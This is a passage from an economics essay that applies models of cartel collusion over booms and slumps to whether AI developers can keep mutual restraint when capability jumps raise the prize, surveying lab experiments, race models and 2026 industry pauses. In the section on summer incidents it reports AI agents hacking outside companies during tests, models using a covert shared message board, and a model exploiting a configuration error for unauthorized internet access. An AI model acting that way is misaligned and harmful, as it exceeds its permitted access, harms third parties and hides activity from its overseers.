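In the other version, players never learned the state of demand, which made the game similar to Green and Porter's model. A player who chose low output and earned 21 cents could not tell whether demand was low and the partner had colluded, or demand was medium and the partner had cheated. Collusion fell to 31 percent under the first payoffs and 41 percent under the second. It also tended to weaken after slumps, declining after four of the six low-demand rounds under the first payoffs and five of the six under the second.

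In the same kind of game, players competed more during booms when they could see demand, and more after slumps when they couldn't. The evidence on slumps is weaker. Under the first payoffs, Green and Porter's form of collusion would not have been worth keeping however long the price war, yet cooperation fell after slumps there too. Rojas reports that under these payoffs pairs colluded in 73 percent of rounds before the first slump and 33 percent afterwards. But the first slump came in round two, so these figures compare the first two rounds with all the others, and cooperation declined over time in every version.

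Earlier experiments that Rojas reviews also separate the effect of seeing demand from the effect of seeing rivals' output. Holcomb and Nelson randomly changed what players learned about their rival's output half the time, and found less collusion than when the information was accurate. Cason and Mason let some players choose whether to share information about demand. Most shared it and then produced less, but players who had no choice about sharing did not collude more when they had the information.

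Rojas changed the ranking of monitoring and demand information before publication. In the draft, monitoring, or seeing the partner's choices, matters most for collusion, and knowing demand doesn't help. In the abstract of the published article, *The Role of Demand Information and Monitoring on Tacit Collusion* (2012), Rojas writes that knowing demand may help more than monitoring, especially as players gain experience. Rojas kept the finding about booms, calling it robust in the published abstract and reporting that collusion "falls dramatically in anticipation of unusually large demand" and then recovers.

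### Growing and shrinking markets

Players in Rojas's game had nothing to gain from forecasting demand, because it was random. In *Collusion in Growing and Shrinking Markets* (2005), Abbink and Brandts instead had pairs of players set prices in a market that either grew or shrank at a constant rate. The shrinking market went through the same levels of demand as the growing one, in reverse order. To make the collusive price obvious, Abbink and Brandts had buyers want a fixed quantity at any price up to a ceiling and nothing above it.

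Theory predicts more collusion in growing markets than in shrinking ones. If a market with two firms grows by a fraction g each round and the firms have a discount factor of δ, cheating is unprofitable as long as δ(1 + g) is at least 0.5. When δ is 0.5, firms can collude in a market growing by 10 percent, where δ(1 + g) is 0.55, but not in one shrinking by 10 percent, where it is 0.45.

In Abbink and Brandts's experiment, players colluded significantly more in the shrinking market than in the growing one, the opposite of what theory predicts. Abbink and Brandts suggest that the prospect of rapidly vanishing profits disciplined them. A price war in a shrinking market wastes the most profitable rounds. In a growing market, the early rounds are worth little, so players may risk undercutting and then find it hard to trust each other when the market is large.

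This result counts against Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction and against Scherer's view that collusion fails in slumps. The two markets differed only in the order of their demand levels, so expected demand did affect the players, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. Timing may explain part of this, because high demand came first in the shrinking market, when the players were new to the game, and last in the growing one, when they knew their partner well and had fewer rounds left in which to benefit from colluding.

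### The influence of past play

Kloosterman (2019), in *Cooperation in stochastic games*, studied a repeated dilemma like Rojas's, in which the game changed at random from round to round. Players' beliefs about later rounds should therefore have affected whether they cooperated now. As predicted, once players had gained enough experience, they cooperated more in the treatments where beliefs about the future favored cooperation.

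Kloosterman found some evidence that players switched between cooperating and cheating within a game as the theory predicts, but stronger evidence that they based their choices on past actions. Some continued cooperating even in games where, in theory, cooperation can't last. Past cooperation may explain why many of Rojas's pairs colluded through booms, when the gain from cheating was larger.

Bart Wilson found similarly persistent prices in an experiment on another way that margins can be countercyclical without collusion. In *What Collusion?* (1998), Wilson argues that a fall in demand can give a seller market power that it can use alone. For example, three sellers can each make 10 units at a cost of $2 per unit, and buyers will pay up to $10 per unit. In a boom, buyers want 32 units, more than the sellers can make, so the competitive price is $10. If demand then falls to 26 units, the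 sellers have spare capacity, and the competitive price drops to $2. But any two sellers can supply only 20 units, so the third can charge $10, sell the remaining 6 and earn $48. No seller will therefore keep its price at $2. Prices exceed the competitive level only in the slump, without any collusion. If demand fell to 18 units instead, any two sellers could serve the whole market, and the third would lose this power.

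Wilson tested the idea in laboratory markets where sellers posted prices. The results supported it when sellers knew one another's costs and capacities. When each seller knew only its own, past prices mattered more. Markets with a history of high prices kept them after demand changed, and competitive markets stayed competitive.

### Small stakes and few firms

The largest prize for cheating in Rojas's game was $1.70, and students earned about $25 to $36 on average in a 90-minute session. A manager deciding whether to break up a cartel may be risking a career or a prison sentence. People may respond differently to large sums, and it isn't obvious whether they would be more careful or more tempted.

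Booms in the experiment were also much larger than most real ones. Under the first payoffs, a boom raised the collusive profit to about 2.6 times its average, compared with an increase of about a quarter for carmakers in 1955, so the players' response does not show that firms would notice a smaller boom. On the other hand, Rojas studied only pairs of players, as did Abbink and Brandts, and Rotemberg and Saloner's mechanism should be stronger with more firms.

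Most of these games leave out features that several of the theories depend on. The players could not build new plants, so the experiments do not test Knittel and Lepore's argument that the cost of capacity determines when collusion is weakest. They could not hire or fire workers and had no debts to repay, so they did not feel the pressure of fixed costs in a slump. Nor did they face fines, leniency programs or new entrants, so a laboratory cartel could not end the way many of the cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's sample did, when a member confessed or outside producers took the cartel's customers.

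### Pricing algorithms

Researchers can avoid the limits of a 90-minute session by having computer programs set the prices, since a program can play a million rounds. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated markets in which a Q-learning program set each firm's price. The program keeps a running score of how profitable each price has been in each situation. It usually picks the highest-scoring price but sometimes tries another at random.

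The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one undercut the others, the rest lowered their prices for a while and then gradually raised them. This resembles a temporary punishment, although nobody had programmed them to punish. The finding held under various forms of uncertainty.

In the main version of these simulations, a program's situation consisted only of the prices in the previous period, so the program could not detect a boom and price differently in it. Testing Rotemberg and Saloner's prediction would require adding the current state of demand to the situation, and testing Haltiwanger and Harrington's would also require adding a forecast. The program would then learn a separate set of scores for each state. If only one period in ten were a boom, it would have a ninth as much practice at pricing in booms as in ordinary times. A researcher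 who found low boom prices would therefore need to check whether the program was limiting the temptation to undercut or had not finished learning.

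## What the models imply when an AI capability jump raises the prize

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. Each may delay, limit or forgo profitable training or releases partly because it expects its rivals to hold back too. A sudden jump in AI capabilities raises what each developer could gain by pressing ahead immediately, much as a boom raises what a colluding firm could gain by undercutting its rivals. Models of collusion imply conditions under which this restraint would survive a jump, but AI development differs from a market for cement or gasoline in ways that can change these conditions.

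### From prices to restraint

Restraint corresponds to charging the high collusive price, and pressing ahead corresponds to undercutting it. The punishment is that rivals go back to racing. The prize is the extra profit that the developers earn together in each period when they all hold back instead of racing, because they spend less on computing power and don't have to match every new release. A developer that presses ahead alone can take most of this prize for a while by winning customers from the others.

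Unlike a cartel's high price, which harms buyers, restraint by AI developers may protect the public. That difference matters for policy, but a developer that wants to be cautious still has to consider whether its rivals will be cautious too.

People who compare an AI slowdown to a cartel usually do so to make a legal point. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, US antitrust law could treat an agreement to slow down as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that four subscribers to AI services have sued on similar grounds. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) worries that the threat of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly help.

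These arguments are about whether restraint is lawful, not whether it would last. An online essay, *Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, comes closer to the second question. It argues that every call for a coordinated pause relies on the folk theorem, the game theory result that players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game if they care enough about the future. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the threat of permanent racing sustains a slowdown, just as the threat of a permanent price war sustains collusion in the basic pricing game. However, the paper cites no work on cartels over the business cycle, and none of these authors applies that work to AI.

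### Three kinds of jump

This example uses invented numbers, not figures from the race models. Two developers, each with a discount factor of 0.6, split a prize of 1 equally in every period as long as both hold back. A developer that presses ahead takes the whole prize once, a gain of 0.5. Its rival then races in every later period, so the developer that pressed ahead loses 0.5 in each, a total loss worth 0.6/0.4 × 0.5 = 0.75 today. The loss exceeds the gain, so both developers hold back. Now a capability jump doubles the prize.

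| Situation | Gain from pressing ahead | Future loss | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 0.5 | 0.75 | Yes |
| The prize doubles for one period | 1.0 | 0.75 | No |
| The prize doubles for good | 1.0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| The prize doubles for good, but the contest has a 20 percent chance of ending before each new period | 1.0 | 0.92 | No |

A capability jump that doubles the prize for one period acts like a boom in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. The gain from cheating doubles while the future loss from punishment stays the same, so collusion is harder to sustain. A permanent doubling raises the gain and the loss in proportion, which leaves the incentive to collude unchanged, as in the basic pricing game.

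If the contest has a one in five chance of ending each period, each developer gives less weight to later periods. The discount factor falls from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the future loss is 0.48/0.52 × 1, or about 0.92, which is less than the gain of 1 from pressing ahead. The developers would have pressed ahead even at the old prize, where the gain would be 0.5 and the loss 0.46. Two equal developers need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to hold back, and in this example any chance of ending above one in six takes them below it. A capability jump could therefore end restraint without raising the prize, if it convinced developers that the contest was nearly over.

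Developers might believe this if they expected someone to gain a lead so large that rivals could never catch up. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* gives this possibility as its main objection to a pause. It describes the race to superintelligence as having an "absorbing" state, which ends the game forever once somebody reaches it. Rivals cannot punish a developer after that point, so the threat of renewed racing applies only before it.

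The example probably understates the problem, because it treats the end of the contest as a loss for both developers. Suppose instead that one of them wins something worth 10, and that pressing ahead now raises a developer's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. The gain from pressing ahead then rises by about 0.23 to 1.23, compared with a loss of 0.92.

Not everyone expects a decisive lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against the case for racing, which treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that advocates may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If the chance of the contest ending were 10 percent per period instead of 20, the future loss would be about 1.17, and restraint would survive the doubled prize. Even at 20 percent, restraint would survive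 if the prize grew by more than about 4 percent per period for as long as the contest lasted.

### Looser rules, or none

Restraint can survive a one-period doubling of the prize. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms respond to a boom by cutting the collusive price, and developers could similarly loosen their rules until the prize they preserve is 1.5 instead of 2. The gain from pressing ahead is then 0.75, which equals the future loss. For example, developers might test new systems for less time before release or raise the level of danger at which they have promised to stop, then tighten the rules again when the surge passes. The model therefore predicts loosened rules more than open repudiation.

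The developers would have to choose nearly the same looser rules without bargaining. At a prize of 1.6, each would gain 0.8 by pressing ahead and would do so. A rival might also mistake a loosened rule for cheating and start to race. If the rules allow only a full pause or none, the developers would race during the surge and pause again afterwards, as in the version of the model where firms can charge only the monopoly price or the competitive one.

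Looser rules would not help if the contest had a 20 percent chance of ending each period. The gain from breaking the rules and the resulting loss would shrink together, so the loss would always be 8 percent smaller than the gain. The developers would have to give up restraint altogether. Loosening rules would therefore be consistent with developers thinking a surge is temporary, and openly repudiating them with developers believing the contest will soon end. But developers could do either for other reasons. For example, one might loosen a rule because it has learned that its systems are less dangerous than it feared.

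### Lasting leads and late punishment

In the pricing game, a firm that cheats loses its advantage as soon as its rivals match its price. But a developer that presses ahead keeps the system it has built, and may still be ahead when its rivals start racing again.

The early formal models of AI races could not represent this problem. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger, and so, surprisingly, can information about one another. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) points out that the model is static, so no team can observe a rival and respond. In a repeated contest, information could instead reduce the danger, because a developer has to detect cheating before it can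 punish it.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes such responses. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed in between. When the more capable firm's systems are ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. When the firms "pace", they advance together at the same speed as safety research.

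Whether the firms race or pace depends on how the risk of disaster compares with two cutoffs. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of full speed. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but racing at all times is not. Between the cutoffs, either can happen. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

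In this version of the model, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. A firm that starts to race gains no lead, because its rival races too, so it has no equivalent of the one-period gain from undercutting. Between the cutoffs, the threat that any departure will start a permanent race is enough to keep both firms pacing, as long as each prefers pacing forever to racing forever.

Firms can again gain from cheating when they can hide their progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's extension, a new system becomes visible, and starts to affect profits and risk, only after a fixed delay. A firm can race unseen during the delay and keep the resulting lead for as long as both firms race afterwards. The table applies their formula to the case above, with a discount rate of 3 per unit of time (the unit is arbitrary) and a constant risk whenever capabilities are ahead of safety.

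| Return on a firm's own progress (α) | Risk of disaster while ahead of safety | Longest delay at which the firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 2.0 | 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 2.2 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

If a capability jump makes progress 10 percent more rewarding, the longest tolerable delay falls by about 40 percent. A delay of half a unit that was harmless before the jump would then end the pacing. A 10 percent rise in the risk more than doubles the longest tolerable delay. If both rise by 10 percent, it hardly changes.

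In the two-developer example, this delay is the length of a period. If the discount factor of 0.6 and the 20 percent chance that the contest ends both apply to a year, and rivals need a year to respond to cheating, restraint fails, as in the table. If rivals could respond within a month instead, the future loss from cheating would be about 16 times the gain. Shorter response times would therefore protect restraint far more than a smaller prize would. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could gain from letting an outside organization, such as the AI evaluator METR, track their internal progress and report it before release.

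### A jump that raises the danger

A boom makes undercutting more profitable, but it doesn't make a price war more harmful to society or to the firms' survival. A capability jump, however, may well make racing more dangerous, which gives developers who expect to suffer from a disaster more reason to hold back. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, drew a similar conclusion when he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities (quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

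*Racing to Ruin* weighs the two effects against each other. Two firms advance their technology until they choose to stop permanently. Advancing carries a risk of disaster that grows with the technology, and stopping removes that risk. In the model's leading example, a firm's profit depends on how good its technology is and whether it is ahead. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, they stop no later than when the percentage gain in profit from advancing further equals the risk.

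With one set of numbers from Fudenberg and Koh's example, the firms stop racing after 3.5 units of time. Doubling the importance of being ahead delays this to 4.7, while doubling the initial risk brings it forward to 1.7. If both double, the firms stop at 2.9, earlier than before the jump. Doubling all profits has no effect, because the firms weigh percentage gains against the risk. A jump makes them race for longer only if it raises the percentage gain from further progress or from being ahead.

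When the risk is high, each firm in this model wants to stop if its rival stops too, so the obstacle is coordination rather than the temptation to keep going. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

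*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about danger. In its model, a greater risk of catastrophe widens the "suicide region" instead of deterring the race. This region is the set of conditions under which developers deploy a system early even though its expected value is negative. The paper refers to a "cancellation effect", presumably because a catastrophe would harm leader and follower alike and so would not affect the choice between leading and following.

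Which of the two results holds depends on what a developer believes its rival will do. If the rival will deploy a dangerous system anyway, holding back gives up the lead without preventing the disaster. If the rival will see the pause and join it, holding back removes the risk, which matters more when the technology is more dangerous. A capability jump that raises the danger could therefore strengthen restraint, but only among developers who already trust one another to reciprocate.

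A jump can also be so large that pausing no longer seems worthwhile. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, systems that are ahead of safety research remain dangerous during a pause until the research catches up. With the numbers in the first row of the delay table, two equal firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise they race, even though neither has cheated or suspects the other of cheating.

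### Developers who disagree about the risk

The models so far assume that both developers rate the danger equally. Suppose the prize doubles for one period in the two-developer example, and one developer expects mutual racing to do it a further 0.3 per period in damage. Its future loss from pressing ahead is 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.2, more than the gain of 1.0, so it wants to hold back. The other developer expects no damage, so its future loss is only 0.75 and it presses ahead, which ends the arrangement even though the first developer would have held back.

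*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of those programs were probably far from the frontier, but even a few more serious competitors would make restraint harder to sustain. Two equal developers can sustain it with a discount factor of 0.6, while three would need at least 0.67.

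A developer may also be unsure what its rival believes. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models this by supposing that a rival may never be willing to stop. In its numerical example, disaster has a 63 percent chance of striking within one unit of time, and each firm gives the other only a one in ten chance of being willing to stop. If it takes two units of time on average to learn that a rival has stopped, the firms can still agree on a date and stop together. If it takes one unit, they always race, because each loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first can count on a willing rival to notice quickly and follow.

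So better monitoring can undermine restraint before it strengthens it, whereas in the basic pricing game faster detection always helps. This is because colluding firms need to know only whether their rivals have cut prices, not whether they are rational. But Fudenberg and Koh's firms start out racing and have to decide who will stop first.

Developers may also respond differently to a jump depending on whether they are ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can either race or pause. In the model, the frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to catch up. The essay *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that pausing can serve a state's own interests under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions now hold.

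The main finding of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory experiment, is that players who fall behind take more risks. In each round, two players choose a safe action, which costs 1 and moves them forward 1 step, or an unsafe one, which costs nothing and moves them 1.5 steps. Each round offers a prize of 4, and the race itself is worth 100. After the fifth round and each later one, the game has a 20 percent chance of ending, the same chance that broke restraint in the two-developer example, and the average game lasts nine rounds. If developers also take more risks when they fall behind, a capability jump by one of them would threaten restraint mainly through the others' reaction, even if the leader had no wish to race.

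In a personal blog post that also appeared on the AI Impacts blog, Katja Grace asks why a pause should be so difficult when only a few people lead the main companies and several of them say that AI poses a huge risk. She doubts that they would fail if they met and decided to pause. The history of cartels supports her up to a point, since firms with far less at stake have kept agreements for years. But those agreements also tended to fail when outside producers grew, and the pause she describes would need the cooperation of people who were not at the meeting.

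Developers could also punish cheating without starting a race. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a broker that arranges for developers to share computing power and data, charges a fee to cover the added risk of faster progress, and shuts out anyone who cheats. An excluded developer loses its future deals, but the others don't have to race. This deters cheating only while those deals are worth more than pressing ahead, and according to the paper, the broker must be in place before capabilities start to advance too quickly.

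## What AI developers have done when the prize rose

During 2026, AI developers made, weakened, dropped and renewed promises to hold back, while their systems improved faster than before. None of them publishes what it would gain by pressing ahead alone, so outsiders have to estimate that gain indirectly.

Faster progress is one sign that the prize has risen. Anthropic let METR review its internal data and interview its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. The faster a company is progressing, the more it gives up by waiting. If progress stopped completely during a delay, six weeks would now set Anthropic back about as much as twelve weeks would have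 a year ago.

Investors also saw a large prize. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, the largest on record. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts the company's value at $2 trillion on the first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese competitors by more than six to 12 months.

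### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed Anthropic to pause if it fell short.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with a new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which its promises to delay depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until it matches them.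 "Highly capable" means roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

These promises don't cover the situation in which several developers are close together and some are careless. Restraint is hardest to keep then, and from Amodei's description of the industry, this may also be the usual situation. By the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic had added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which is weaker than the old promise.

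Anthropic's main reason was that one developer's pause might not make the world safer. If others kept going without strong safeguards, it wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened. In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) added that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that politicians had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and that no company might be able to meet the highest safety levels alone.

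Futurism quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

Other developers already had similar clauses. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) made the company's adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers adopted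 similar ones.

These clauses are a little like a colluding firm's threat to return to competitive prices, since rivals can see from them that a careless release may lead others to loosen their safeguards. But the companies do not present them as threats, and OpenAI's response would be mild because it has promised to remain more protective. A capability jump would trigger such a clause only if a rival acted on it.

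### Holding back while ahead

Anthropic began holding back a new model, Mythos, in the same month that it dropped the pledge. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, Amodei said on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

Anthropic had done something similar before. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company delayed releasing its first Claude model by about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety. Both delays suggest that Anthropic was willing to give up some of a valuable lead even without an agreement with its rivals. A developer that is ahead also risks less by waiting, because it may still be ahead when it releases the model.

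### The summer incidents

The next round of restraint followed a series of accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months trained models with access to an improvised shared message board, which it discovered only after the Hugging Face attack.

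OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). At the end of August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Training environments are simulated tasks in which models learn by trial and error. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

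On August 19, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when every driver must slow down and nobody may overtake. He noted that AI developers had no formal agreement requiring this. Each company that slowed down had just found security failures in its own work, which is enough to explain the timing, although several rivals slowing down at once looks like tacit collusion.

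Some people in the industry did want coordination. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of the leading developers, including Amodei, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to slow AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes critics who accused the signatories of seeking favorable regulation, or of asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. On the second criticism, however, each company controls only its own work, and a joint decision to stop might break antitrust law.

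OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after classifying it as its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, the highest in its framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full cyber features to a small group of testers. This resembles the loosened rules that the economic models predict during a temporary surge. It could equally be ordinary product design, since OpenAI could earn most of the revenue without selling the most dangerous features.

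### The September proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued on September 12 that developers must improve their models more slowly. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also worried that within six to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

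Anthropic committed on its own to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work. Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries also agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments seek a similar understanding with authoritarian states. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage, which is the same reasoning colluding firms rely on.

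Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and cited Meta's own delay of Muse, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

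Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major developers, but added that other forces were still pushing for speed. Customers may be one such force. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reported that the pledges worried some startups that buy from the two companies. If such customers switched to a developer that had made no pledge, that developer would gain more by pressing ahead.

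Amodei's essay had said that pacing did not mean halting training, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after it. Two days before that release, OpenAI had stopped work on its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behavior.

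### From October to December

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its defenses and fixed the flaws they found. But OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for 22 days, rivals who relied on public statements would have thought that training was still paused.

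Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a commentary hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and November 18. Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that developers should slow down. He announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei asked Congress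 to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer.

Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over Chinese developers.

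On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence, which developers could raise as their safeguards improved. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also wanted common standards, so that companies that take time over safety do not lose out to faster ones. It adds that OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively. OpenAI does not seem to have announced a new delay of its own.

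The developers would still need a way to check on one another. OpenAI suggested measuring a model's intelligence by how accurately it predicts the next piece of text. UA.News reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that developers calculate this measure differently, so their results are hard to compare. It also reports that OpenAI's proposal did not specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules, and that OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

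Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the company postponed anything, because only Anthropic knew the original date. But Anthropic had already told prospective investors in an October filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and Tech Trenches acknowledges that a false statement there would carry legal risk. METR's review of Anthropic's data also suggests that outside evaluators could monitor such a delay if a company let them.

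Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has the opposite worry. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

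### The cases together

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | What had raised the prize | Rivals' position | What happened | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic's pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | Rapid progress in AI | Advancing, though none had yet exploited a pause | Dropped in favor of promises that depend on rivals | A lone pause could let the least careful developers set the pace |
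| February–June | Anthropic's delay of Mythos | A new model ahead of its rivals | Several months behind | Held for four months, then released | The company's mission, according to Amodei |
| August | OpenAI's training pause | Work on Astra | Dealing with incidents of their own | Resumed by August 28 | The Hugging Face attack |
| August | Anthropic's pause of risky training environments | General progress | OpenAI also pausing | Lasted several weeks | Security and alignment failures |
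| By September | Meta's delay of a Muse model | General progress | OpenAI and Anthropic calling for a slowdown | Launch delayed | Safety and security |
| September | OpenAI's limits on Astra's cyber features | Astra's new capabilities | No public commitment to match the limits | Released with the limits | Risk of misuse for hacking |
| September | Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier | Faster progress since the summer | OpenAI and xAI supportive, Meta unconvinced | Evaluators began work at Anthropic, but developers agreed no joint limit on speed | Safety work needed time to catch up |
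| September 20–October 1 | OpenAI's second training pause | General progress | Anthropic released Opus 5.5 | Resumed after 11 days | A model's unauthorized internet access |
| September 28 | OpenAI's hold on GPT-6.1 Astra | A more capable model | Anthropic had just released Opus 5.5 | Rollout halted | The model's unauthorized behavior |
| November | Anthropic's pretraining delay and release pause | Development about twice as fast as a year earlier | Google had released four models | Still in force in early December | A higher standard of security and alignment |

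### Which cases test the theory

A case can test the models of collusion only if the developer's restraint depended on what rivals did and the prize rose at a known time. In most cases in the table, the restraint did not depend on rivals.

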